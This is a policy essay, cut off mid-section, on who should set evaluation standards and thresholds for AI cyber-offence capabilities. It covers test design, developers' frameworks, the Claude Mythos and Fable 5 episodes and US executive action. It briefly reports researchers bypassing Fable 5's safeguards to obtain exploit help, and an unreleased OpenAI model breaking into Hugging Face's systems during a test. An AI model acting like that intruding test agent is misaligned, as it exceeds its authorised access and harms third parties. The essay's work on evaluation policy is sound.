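# Who should write evaluation standards for dangerous AI cyber capabilities

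## What a cyber evaluation standard contains and who might write it

Some AI models can read a program, find a flaw in it and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something its owner never intended. Defenders want this ability so they can repair flaws before attackers find them, but attackers want the same ability. Developers therefore test new models for cyber ability, and when a model scores high enough, they add safeguards or restrict who may use it. An evaluation standard is a shared set of rules for what to test, how to test it, what result counts, and what follows from that result.

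The United States has no agreed standard for evaluating dangerous AI cyber capabilities, nor has it agreed on who should write one. The companies that build the models have written rules for themselves. Two federal bodies, a standards agency and an intelligence agency, have overlapping roles, and a British institute and various private testers do some of the same work. These candidates are easier to compare if the standard is divided into parts, because a body that is good at one part may be poorly suited to another.

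### The four parts of a standard

A standard starts from a threat model, an account of who could do what harm with a model and by which steps. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, describes how developers build one in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers write out the "kill chain", the sequence of steps in a cyberattack, and look for the steps where attackers usually get stuck. Helping people past one of those steps matters more than speeding up an easy one. This work is partly empirical, since it draws on records of past attacks, but the choice of attacker is a judgement. The Forum found that its members mostly write thresholds around low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, although those groups could do the greatest harm. It also left open whether to worry more about many slightly improved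 novices or about one actor who can now mount a single huge attack. The choice between these two threat models could change whether a model is judged dangerous.

A standard also has to define the test and what its score measures. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, observes that claims about an AI system's capabilities often don't match what the benchmark measured. Its example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on correct answers to maths problems. The cyber equivalent would be to report success at hacking puzzles as the ability to break into a bank. Someone must also choose which kind of accuracy to report. A NIST publication summarised by Executive Gov separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its estimated accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the two can differ. Results also depend on elicitation, meaning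 the effort, tools, attempts and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. The Forum concedes that companies have no standard way of doing this, which makes different developers' results hard to compare.

The threshold is the level of ability at which a model enters a capability tier, a named level such as "High" to which a developer attaches specific precautions. A threshold can also be based on the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, or on an estimated probability of harm, which is what people care about but is very hard to estimate. Most developers base theirs on capabilities. Several companies set the threshold at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker, and the Forum acknowledges that a developer has to use its own judgement about what those words mean. According to the same report,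 nobody knows which precise combination of test results shows that a model has crossed the threshold.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues for describing risk with numbers instead of adjectives, in the form of an X% chance of Y harm. It suggests that cybersecurity is one of the better places to try this, because organisations already report cyber incidents, which provides a baseline, and because small harms to weak targets should show up before large harms to strong ones. But if ability jumps between one model and the next, the small incidents may not arrive early enough for anyone to learn from them. Even with perfect estimates, someone would still have to decide how much risk to accept. In the paper's example, society might accept a 1% chance of serious harm and refuse a 5% chance, and no experiment can determine where to draw the line between them. The paper calls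 the question of who sets these levels political, and notes that governments have so far left it to the companies.

The last part of a standard is the consequence, which can range from a filter on the model's answers to a halt in development. A common middle course is to release a model first to vetted security professionals and widen access later. Testers can measure how well a filter blocks harmful requests, but not whether the blocking is worth its drawbacks, some of which fall on defenders. The Frontier Model Forum notes that small organisations may lack the staff to pass a strict vetting process and so lose a tool they could have used to protect themselves. The Forum also says that the final decision on acceptable trade-offs needs input from policymakers and outside experts, which is a notable concession from an industry body whose members' frameworks leave that decision to the companies.

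### Kinds of test

Evaluators use five main kinds of test for cyber ability, listed here roughly from least to most realistic and expensive. Knowledge questions, many of them multiple choice, test what a model knows about the field. Capture-the-flag tasks, borrowed from human hacking competitions, put the model in an isolated environment where it must solve a security puzzle, often by retrieving a hidden string of text called the flag. In exploit-development tests, the model gets software with a real vulnerability and must produce a working attack. A cyber range is a simulated network where the model must chain steps together, from finding a way in to gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and reaching a target. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model helps people by giving one group the model and another group ordinary resources such as a search engine, then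 comparing how far each gets with the same task.

Each of these can mislead. Models may have seen the questions, or published solutions to the puzzles, during training. Once models score near the top of a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish between them. Capture-the-flag tasks tell the model exactly what to look for, which real attackers don't know in advance. The Frontier Model Forum warns that ranges may not reflect real conditions because the simulated networks have no defenders. Uplift trials avoid some of these problems but are difficult to run. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* and found methodological problems at every stage of such studies. Researchers are now trying remedies such as shared task libraries.

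The kinds of test also measure different things, so the threat model should determine which one counts. If the concern is that a model's help could make a novice dangerous, an uplift trial measures this directly and a cyber range only indirectly. A cyber range is the more direct test if the concern is that a model could carry out an attack alone. If a standard sets a threshold without specifying the kind of test, whoever runs the evaluation makes that choice.

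Shared methods are still at an early stage. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a request for comments that closed in March 2026, the agency described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Its draft on uplift trials came later still. NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November and is taking comments until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current administration's term for AI.)

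### How the number of attempts changes the result

Suppose a model succeeds at an exploit task in 30% of single attempts, and a standard sets the threshold at 50%. With one attempt, the model falls below the threshold. With two independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7², or 51%, which is above the threshold. With ten, the chance is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Whether the same model crosses the threshold therefore depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

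If a standard allows ten attempts, a model needs a success rate of only about 6.7% per attempt to have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. A standard with the same 50% threshold but only one attempt requires a per-attempt success rate more than seven times as high.

The assumption that attempts are independent can be badly wrong over a set of tasks. If a model always solves thirty of a hundred tasks and never solves the other seventy, its average is 30%, and it will still be 30% after ten attempts at each task. An average of 30% on single attempts is compatible with anything from 30% to 97% on ten, depending on how evenly the successes are spread over the tasks, and real models fall somewhere in between. A tester who wants to know the ten-attempt score has to run the attempts and report the results task by task.

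The number the standard should use depends on the attacker. An attacker who has a copy of the target software can let a model try all night, and will know at once when an exploit works. The ten-attempt figure is relevant for that attacker, and a hundred-attempt figure might be more so. An intruder inside a closely watched network may get only one try before an alarm goes off. The threat model, as well as the test, should therefore specify the number of attempts and the computing power available, since ten attempts use about ten times as much as one. NIST lists the underlying problem, how to tell best-case or worst-case performance from average reliability, among its open questions about AI measurement.

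### The candidates

**Developers and the Frontier Model Forum.** The companies that build the models see them first and know the most about getting good performance out of them. The Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Every member has published a frontier AI framework, which is a policy on severe risks that sets out the company's own thresholds, tests and precautions. The Forum compares these frameworks and publishes what its members agree on.

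**NIST and CAISSI.** NIST is part of the Commerce Department and does not regulate anyone. It publishes measurement methods and guidance, and helps industry write voluntary standards. CAISSI, the federal government's centre for testing commercial AI, is part of NIST and has had three names in about three years.

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, whose administration also told NIST to set up a related consortium, which started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners (The National, 2026). On 3 June 2025 President Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its full title. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a move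 from safety to "secure innovation" and found the announcement somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick promised both to keep to national security standards and not to let them limit innovators. The centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after an executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch (Open Magazine, *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy*).

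The second change seems to have been mostly in vocabulary. The opening items of the 2025 mandate, as reproduced by the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, closely match those in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The mandate makes the centre industry's main government contact for testing. The centre develops guidelines, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with cybersecurity listed as the first example. It also evaluates foreign models and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods. It must also guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which is an unusual duty for a body that tests the same technology for danger. The mandate does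 not let CAISSI demand access to a model or set a binding threshold.

The centre's freedom to publish has also come into question. Budd (2026), a US senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about press reports that the administration had ordered the centre to stop publishing its test findings, and asked them to allow publication as far as possible. Publication did not stop altogether. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an entry on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Because that entry concerns a foreign model, it does not show whether the centre can still publish findings on an American developer's unreleased model.

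**The National Security Agency (NSA)** gathers foreign intelligence from communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has practical experience of both attack and defence. Its director uses a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

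The **UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** is the British government's body for testing advanced AI. It has worked with the American centre more than once. Their 2024 pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model included capture-the-flag tasks and a cyber range. AISI can't set rules for the United States, but it can test the same models and offer methods for others to copy.

Independent evaluators test models. Independent auditors check whether a developer did what its own policy or an outside rule required, so they need access to records and staff as well as the model. The Frontier Model Forum says that firms use outside assessors "in some cases", and that specialist security companies have experience with many developers' models that no single developer's team has.

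### Four separate jobs

A standard specifies the threat model, the choice of test, the threshold and the consequence. People who argue that one of these bodies should "set the standard" may mean that it should write the standard, run the test, decide from the results which tier the model belongs in, or make sure that the consequence follows.

One organisation can do all four jobs, as a company does under its own framework. The jobs can also be split. For example, NIST could write a method that a private laboratory applies, while a security agency decides the tier. Arguments for a candidate usually support giving it only one or two of the jobs. The NSA's long experience of real intrusions is a good reason to have it help with the threat model, but has little bearing on whether it should rule on an American company's product. Developers' skill at elicitation is a reason to involve them in testing,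 but a much weaker reason to let them decide whether their own model is too dangerous to sell freely.

The divisions hold only if the standard's text is precise. If a standard sets a threshold of 50% but omits the number of attempts, the tester can determine the outcome for a model like the one above by choosing that number. If its author writes only "significant uplift", whoever decides the tier in effect sets the threshold for each model. A body that wins the right to draft the standard could therefore give most of the power to others by drafting it vaguely.

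Enforcement has the fewest candidates. NIST has no regulatory powers, CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and the order that gives the NSA its role expressly creates no licensing requirement. An outside evaluator can publish a bad result if its contract allows it. For now, a developer that ignores an unwelcome finding mainly breaks its own published policy.

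## Why thresholds are being set before statute

A developer with a finished model has to choose whether to release it, to whom, and with which safeguards, without waiting for Congress to settle who decides. That choice applies a threshold even if no law defines one. A company that sells one model to the public and offers the next only to vetted security teams has set a threshold somewhere between the two, whether or not it can say where. The next developer with a similar model then has to explain why it is doing the same or something different, and officials need a name for what now worries them. This happened in spring 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos.

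### The Mythos decision

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several Linux vulnerabilities to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine.

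Later checks mostly bear this out. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, reviewed 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical in open-source projects. According to Anthropic's May progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), 90.6% of the reviewed flaws were real, but only 62.4% deserved the severity rating.

The formal benchmarks were much less informative. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the tasks that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag puzzles, on each of ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about leading models and put more weight on work with real software. In one test, it gave the model crashes from Firefox 147 and asked for working exploits. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed this twice in several hundred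 attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, although nearly all its successes used the same two bugs. When Anthropic removed those bugs, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Outside testers found that it could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network but not one on industrial systems.

Anthropic held the model back on the grounds that the abilities that help defenders would also speed up attackers if anyone could buy them. Yet a footnote to the system card says that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The card's summary of the assessment under that policy, which is Anthropic's frontier AI framework, covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattack. It concludes that catastrophic risks remain low.

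So Anthropic restricted the model on a judgement that its own framework didn't call for. The company deserves credit for giving up sales when nobody forced it to. But outsiders had no published rule to check the decision against, and the framework would not have stopped Anthropic if it had decided the other way. The May report, six weeks later, came closest to providing a rule. It explained that no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On that reasoning, a model crosses the threshold when its abilities exceed what the available safeguards can handle, and better safeguards can bring it back under.

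Anthropic also chose who got access. It named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the criterion that a successful attack on the partner's code could be catastrophic. For most partners, this meant that an attack might affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to rank software, but it also meant that a private company decided whose systems get protected first.

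The US government soon had a say as well. Anthropic says that several weeks of work with US officials and others shaped the June expansion. When the European Commission asked for access, Anthropic replied that it needed Washington's permission, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

### How a product name became a tier

In the April announcement, Anthropic said its eventual goal was for users to deploy "Mythos-class models" safely at scale, but it didn't define the term. It invited other developers to join in "helping to set the standards for the industry", but suggested that an independent body might be the right place for this work in the medium term.

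Other people picked up the phrase within weeks. In *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn't Ready*, Bailey (2026) wanted government defenders to get "Mythos-class capabilities" faster. Rosen and Covino warned in a policy memo, *After Mythos*, that America's adversaries would eventually have "Mythos-level capabilities". By June the phrase was common in news coverage, as in the Axios headline *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

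None of these uses comes with a test, a score or a number of attempts. On 2 June Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, but Rosen and Covino had already written in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reportedly shown similar cyber capabilities. Both statements could be true if one refers to finding flaws and the other to finding and exploiting them without help, or if the testers allowed different computing budgets. A regulator would have to define "Mythos-class" before writing it into a rule.

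The restrictions attached to the "Mythos-class" tier also changed within nine weeks. In April, the public couldn't use a Mythos-class model. On 2 June Anthropic said it had yet to develop the robust safeguards that a general release would need. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, but it has safeguards that pass risky cyber and biology requests to a weaker model.

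Anthropic had evidence for the change. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). But Anthropic had set the condition for release and also decided when it had met that condition.

Anthropic has since made the restricted programme a regular part of its business. In October it introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved existing Glasswing members into one of them. OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers and to government and corporate partners, which Axios describes as a similar approach. The two companies face the same problem and could easily have arrived at the same answer independently.

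### From talk of mandatory review to a voluntary order

The Trump administration started from the opposite position. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a Biden order that required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government before release. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that after the Mythos announcement, the Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model.

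On 5 May, by Bailey's account, Politico reported that the White House was circulating a 16-page draft executive order that included a system to review the most capable models before release. The next day Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that future models might have to be proven safe before release, "Just like an FDA drug", which the US Food and Drug Administration must approve before it can be sold. By that evening the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had backed away from the idea. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration was considering mandatory reviews of all new models, and that nobody yet knew what testing standards NIST's testing centre, then still called CAISI, would use. The article was about the centre's new testing agreements with three developers.

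The draft that reached the president was voluntary. It would have let developers give the government access to their most cyber-capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The White House invited technology executives to a signing on 21 May and then cancelled it. In *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, Lennett (2026) attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. The president said he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China.

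The president signed a revised order on 2 June. Its main change was to shorten a 90-day period to 30 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found only one other notable difference, that NIST's advice would go through the Commerce Secretary. In these accounts, the number changed because of lobbying, and nobody seems to have based it on how long a good evaluation takes.

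The length of the access period matters because it affects how soon trusted partners can use a model. Press reports, including O'Brien's, described a review before public release, but the Federal Register text places the access period before release to "other trusted partners", which is an earlier date. An early version of Mythos Preview went into internal use on 24 February, and by 7 April many partners had been using the model for several weeks. If the government had received it on 24 February and used the full period, the signed order would have allowed partner access from 26 March, and the draft only from 25 May. The draft's longer review would have given evaluators two more months, but it would also have delayed access by two months for the people repairing browsers and operating systems.

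### A government threshold without a statute

The order is voluntary, but the government showed that it could stop a release by other means. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic repeated the work and found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the exploit. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Bove (2026) calls the outcome "a fragile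 truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

Most of that account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to play the finding down. Still, the episode qualifies the point that a developer mainly answers to its own policy, because the government also applied a threshold in June. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, so other developers could not tell from it what to avoid. Anthropic also observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on such a finding.

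### The bills in Congress

At least four bills pending in 2026 touched on the subject, and none appears to set a cyber threshold.

Representative Don Beyer introduced H.R. 8094, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), on 26 March, twelve days before the Mythos announcement. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to make developers publish information about their models. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*, it covers training data, safety test results and known risks, and applies to models with more than 10 million monthly users. It would almost certainly not have applied to Mythos Preview, which was available to only a few dozen organisations. The bill is part of a separate debate over whether one federal disclosure rule should replace several state ones, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency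 Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) explains.

Representative Darin LaHood and three colleagues introduced H.R. 3919, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), on 11 June 2025. It would have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting AI technology. The summary in AGORA's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* describes work on vulnerabilities in AI systems and responses to threats against them, plus progress reports to Congress. Capability thresholds address a different problem, which is attacks carried out using AI. A Senate bill with nearly the same name, summarised in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*, calls for similar guidance from the NSA. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act* is meant to improve identification of AI risks and increase coordination,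 but the committee's summary mentions no test or level of capability.

The two House bills with a traceable record had not advanced beyond referral to committee. LegiScan's page *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* listed no later action on H.R. 8094 as of 30 August, and WTFVote's page *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* listed none on H.R. 3919 as of 16 June. Either bill may have advanced since, but any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, which was about four weeks away in early December.

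| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| Mythos announcement (7 April) to first report of a draft order (5 May) | 28 |
| Mythos announcement to cancelled signing (21 May) | 44 |
| Cancelled signing to signed order (2 June) | 12 |
| Mythos announcement to signed order | 56 |
| Mythos announcement to general release of Fable 5 (9 June) | 63 |
| Mythos announcement to the order's deadline for a classified threshold (1 August) | 116 |
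| H.R. 8094 in committee, up to 30 August 2026 | 157 |
| H.R. 3919 in committee, up to 16 June 2026 | 370 |

H.R. 3919 had spent more than six times as long in committee as the White House took to issue an order after the Mythos announcement. The comparison is a little unfair to Congress, since most bills die in committee and an executive order needs only one signature, but it does show who can act in time. Even the White House was slow enough that Anthropic was a week from general release.

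### Whether to legislate now

The argument for waiting is that Congress would probably choose the wrong test. If it had passed a law in 2025 restricting any model able to solve 80% of Cybench, Mythos Preview would have easily crossed that threshold, but many models that nobody worries about would eventually have crossed it too, and the law would have restricted them all. Rosen and Covino say that benchmarks saturate as fast as capabilities advance, and they estimate that model performance doubles every four months. At that rate, performance grows eightfold in a year, and by June H.R. 3919 had been in committee for about that long.

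A statute also has to define what it regulates, and better benchmarks won't solve that problem. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis PPC Land reports, points out that a model can look unremarkable when tested alone but become a potent cyber tool once someone connects it to other software and real networks. Too narrow a definition would let dangerous systems escape regulation, while too broad a one would leave the few people able to do the evaluations without enough time. Bailey, who wants closer cooperation between government and developers, thinks the comparison with drug approval fails for a related reason, since the FDA deals with stable, well-understood products.

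But the alternatives to a statute have all looked fragile. Bailey notes that AI policy built on executive orders gets revoked when power changes hands, as Biden's was. He adds that the technical work tends to survive, and Rosen and Covino would protect it by giving NIST's testing centre a basis in law and at least $84 million a year. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute raised another worry, telling O'Brien that leaving so much to the discretion of the NSA's director could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it is fighting with. He named Anthropic, which was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The June suspension doesn't confirm his prediction, because it came through export controls rather than the NSA, but it is the kind of unexplained action he had in mind.

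Anthropic wants legislation too. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that had just lost its main product for a few weeks would naturally prefer predictable rules, especially ones that bind its competitors equally, but Anthropic was asking Congress to create a power that officials could use against it.

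The objection that tests become outdated is a good one against a statute that contains the test, but it is much weaker against a statute that sets out who chooses the test, how often they must revise it, what reasons they must publish and how a developer can appeal. Congress could pass the second kind without mentioning a benchmark. Deciding which body to name is harder, because a wrong choice would be difficult to undo and there is still little evidence about who can do the work. Congress therefore has reason to take care over the final decision-maker, but little reason to delay requirements for published reasons and appeals, which would be useful whoever decides.

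Waiting for a statute would also leave several more developers to decide for themselves what to release and to whom, if Anthropic's forecast is even roughly right. On 2 June, the company forecast that many others would have Mythos-class models between December 2026 and June 2027. If Congress passed a law in January 2027 and gave an agency a year to write the rules, as H.R. 8094 does, the rules would arrive in January 2028.

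## The case for AI developers

The case for letting AI developers write the standards is that they see a dangerous capability before anyone else does and can replace an outdated test within weeks. On this view, standards written by outsiders would always be out of date. The argument doesn't depend on developers having good intentions.

### What developers can see and do

A developer can act on test results before a model is finished, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026. On 6 August, after a few days of internal test results, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached Critical, the top cyber tier in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. A body that tests finished models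 would probably have come too late for that decision. A model can also do harm before its release. During a cyber test earlier in the summer, another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Developers also have versions of a model that the public never gets. This matters because a released model refuses many dangerous requests, and tests score a refusal the same as a failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 63% on one biology test, but would have scored 90% if every refusal counted as a correct answer. The direct way to measure the model's actual ability is to test a version trained without the refusals. OpenAI lent such a version to an outside biology tester, but only the developer can supply one.

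Tests go out of date quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By the time it released Astra, OpenAI had retired its internal capture-the-flag test because the test had become too easy for its models. NIST is taking comments on its draft about uplift trials for 90 days, and the score on the 2025 exercise nearly tripled in about that time.

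Developers also learn from their users' activity. An attacker can split an operation into steps that each look harmless and spread them over several sessions, accounts and products. The developer has a chance of piecing the steps together because it holds the logs, which a government tester with a month's access to the model would not have.

Developers also bear the burden of caution. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. But this is the weakest part of the case, because such burdens give a company a reason to avoid false alarms, and when it misses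 a real danger, someone else may be harmed first, as Hugging Face was.

### How three frameworks treat cyberattack

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists twelve developers that have published frontier AI frameworks. Three of these developers handle the same danger very differently.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the most specific. It has two cyber tiers, whose wording the Frontier Model Forum reproduces. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", whether by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" (systems with decent protection) or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model is Critical if it can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" against "many hardened real-world critical systems"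 with no human help. (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

OpenAI rates a model using benchmarks, tests by its own experts and results from outside testers. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides whether they are enough. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July. It announced in August that it would revise the framework, but still applied these thresholds to Astra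 in September.

The Frontier Model Forum's February table lists a single cyber tier for Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, called Cyber uplift level 1. A model reaches it by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". To apply this definition, someone has to estimate how much more harm attackers would do with the model than without it, and decide whether that is "sufficient". The only benchmark the Forum lists as cited by Google DeepMind is SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model fixes ordinary software bugs and is a rather distant proxy for harm at severe scale. The company judges for itself whether a model has reached the level and, if it has, must add safeguards.

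Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has no cyber threshold. It sets thresholds for four other dangers: help with known types of chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. This is why Anthropic could withhold Claude Mythos without the policy requiring it. The company's periodic Risk Reports must cover those four dangers and may cover more. The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, make the final decision on each report and on any release that depends on it.

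Anthropic covers cyberattack in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it publishes to comply with a California law and which includes capability tiers for cyber offence. For Fable 5, it also sorts users' cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and its filters treat each group differently, SecurityBrief New Zealand reported. Those groups classify requests, so they can't be used to decide when a model is too capable to sell.

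| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 |
| Cyber tiers | High and Critical | Cyber uplift level 1 | None; a separate compliance document has some |
| What the threshold describes | What the model can do, and against how well protected a target | How much extra harm attackers would do | Nothing for cyber |
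| Evidence | Benchmarks, in-house expert tests, outside testers | One general coding benchmark in the Forum's list | Cyber tests in system cards, with no threshold in this policy to compare them with |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Additional safeguards | Nothing automatic; Anthropic decides case by case |

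Suppose a model can find an unknown flaw in a fully patched operating system and write a working exploit for it without human help. OpenAI would have to rate it at least High. Whether it is Critical depends on how many other systems it can do this to, because the framework uses the word "many". Under Google DeepMind's wording, the classification depends on an estimate of the harm, so the same ability might fall below Google DeepMind's level if defenders had the model first and fixed the flaws it found. The ability crosses no threshold in Anthropic's policy.

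Other developers would classify the model by different criteria. Meta's second cyber threshold covers automated exploitation of critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them", so the model's classification would depend partly on how fast defenders work. Microsoft's rating would depend on the user's skill. The model would be High if it gave a person of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly destructive attacks, and Critical if it helped a novice find and exploit major vulnerabilities.

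### What the developers have agreed on

Despite these differences, the Forum's report of 13 February 2026 finds that most members' thresholds consider whether a model might let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks, and whether it might carry out a complete attack alone. Nearly every member also treats the discovery of zero-days as a warning sign. The report distinguishes deliberate misuse from hazards that arise without a malicious user, but the safeguards it lists are mainly for misuse. That emphasis already looks dated because OpenAI's own test agents broke into Hugging Face.

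The report describes testing a model's capabilities at three points: before the developer adds safeguards, after it adds them, and again close to release, in case late training has changed the model. It recommends against assigning a tier based on one result. Developers should instead check whether the model does much better than existing tools at several of the steps that slow attackers down. The Forum's list includes planning an attack, discovering a zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a network and attacking a hardened target without help. The report also suggests a quick first filter: checking how much computing power went into training, then comparing the model's general ability with that of a known model.

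The report groups safeguards into five kinds. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, though the methods are still experimental. They can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, but further training can undo that. The other three are detecting misuse as it happens, restricting who gets access, and giving defenders tools and information. The Forum declines to recommend a particular combination.

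Each company therefore decides what counts as "significant" help, how well protected a "hardened" target must be, how much evidence is enough, and which safeguards are adequate. Those choices determine whether a model is restricted at all. The Forum has given its members a shared vocabulary and a sensible list of things to test, but two companies could follow the report faithfully and put the same model in different tiers.

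### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published an unusually full account of how it placed Astra in the Critical tier. The first results were too high to be very informative. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, into an attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest setting for how long it reasons. The scoring is generous, since a model gets full credit for a flaw if any one of five attempts ends with it running code of its choice. A model that succeeded in half its attempts at each flaw would still be expected to get full credit on about 97% of them, if the attempts were independent.

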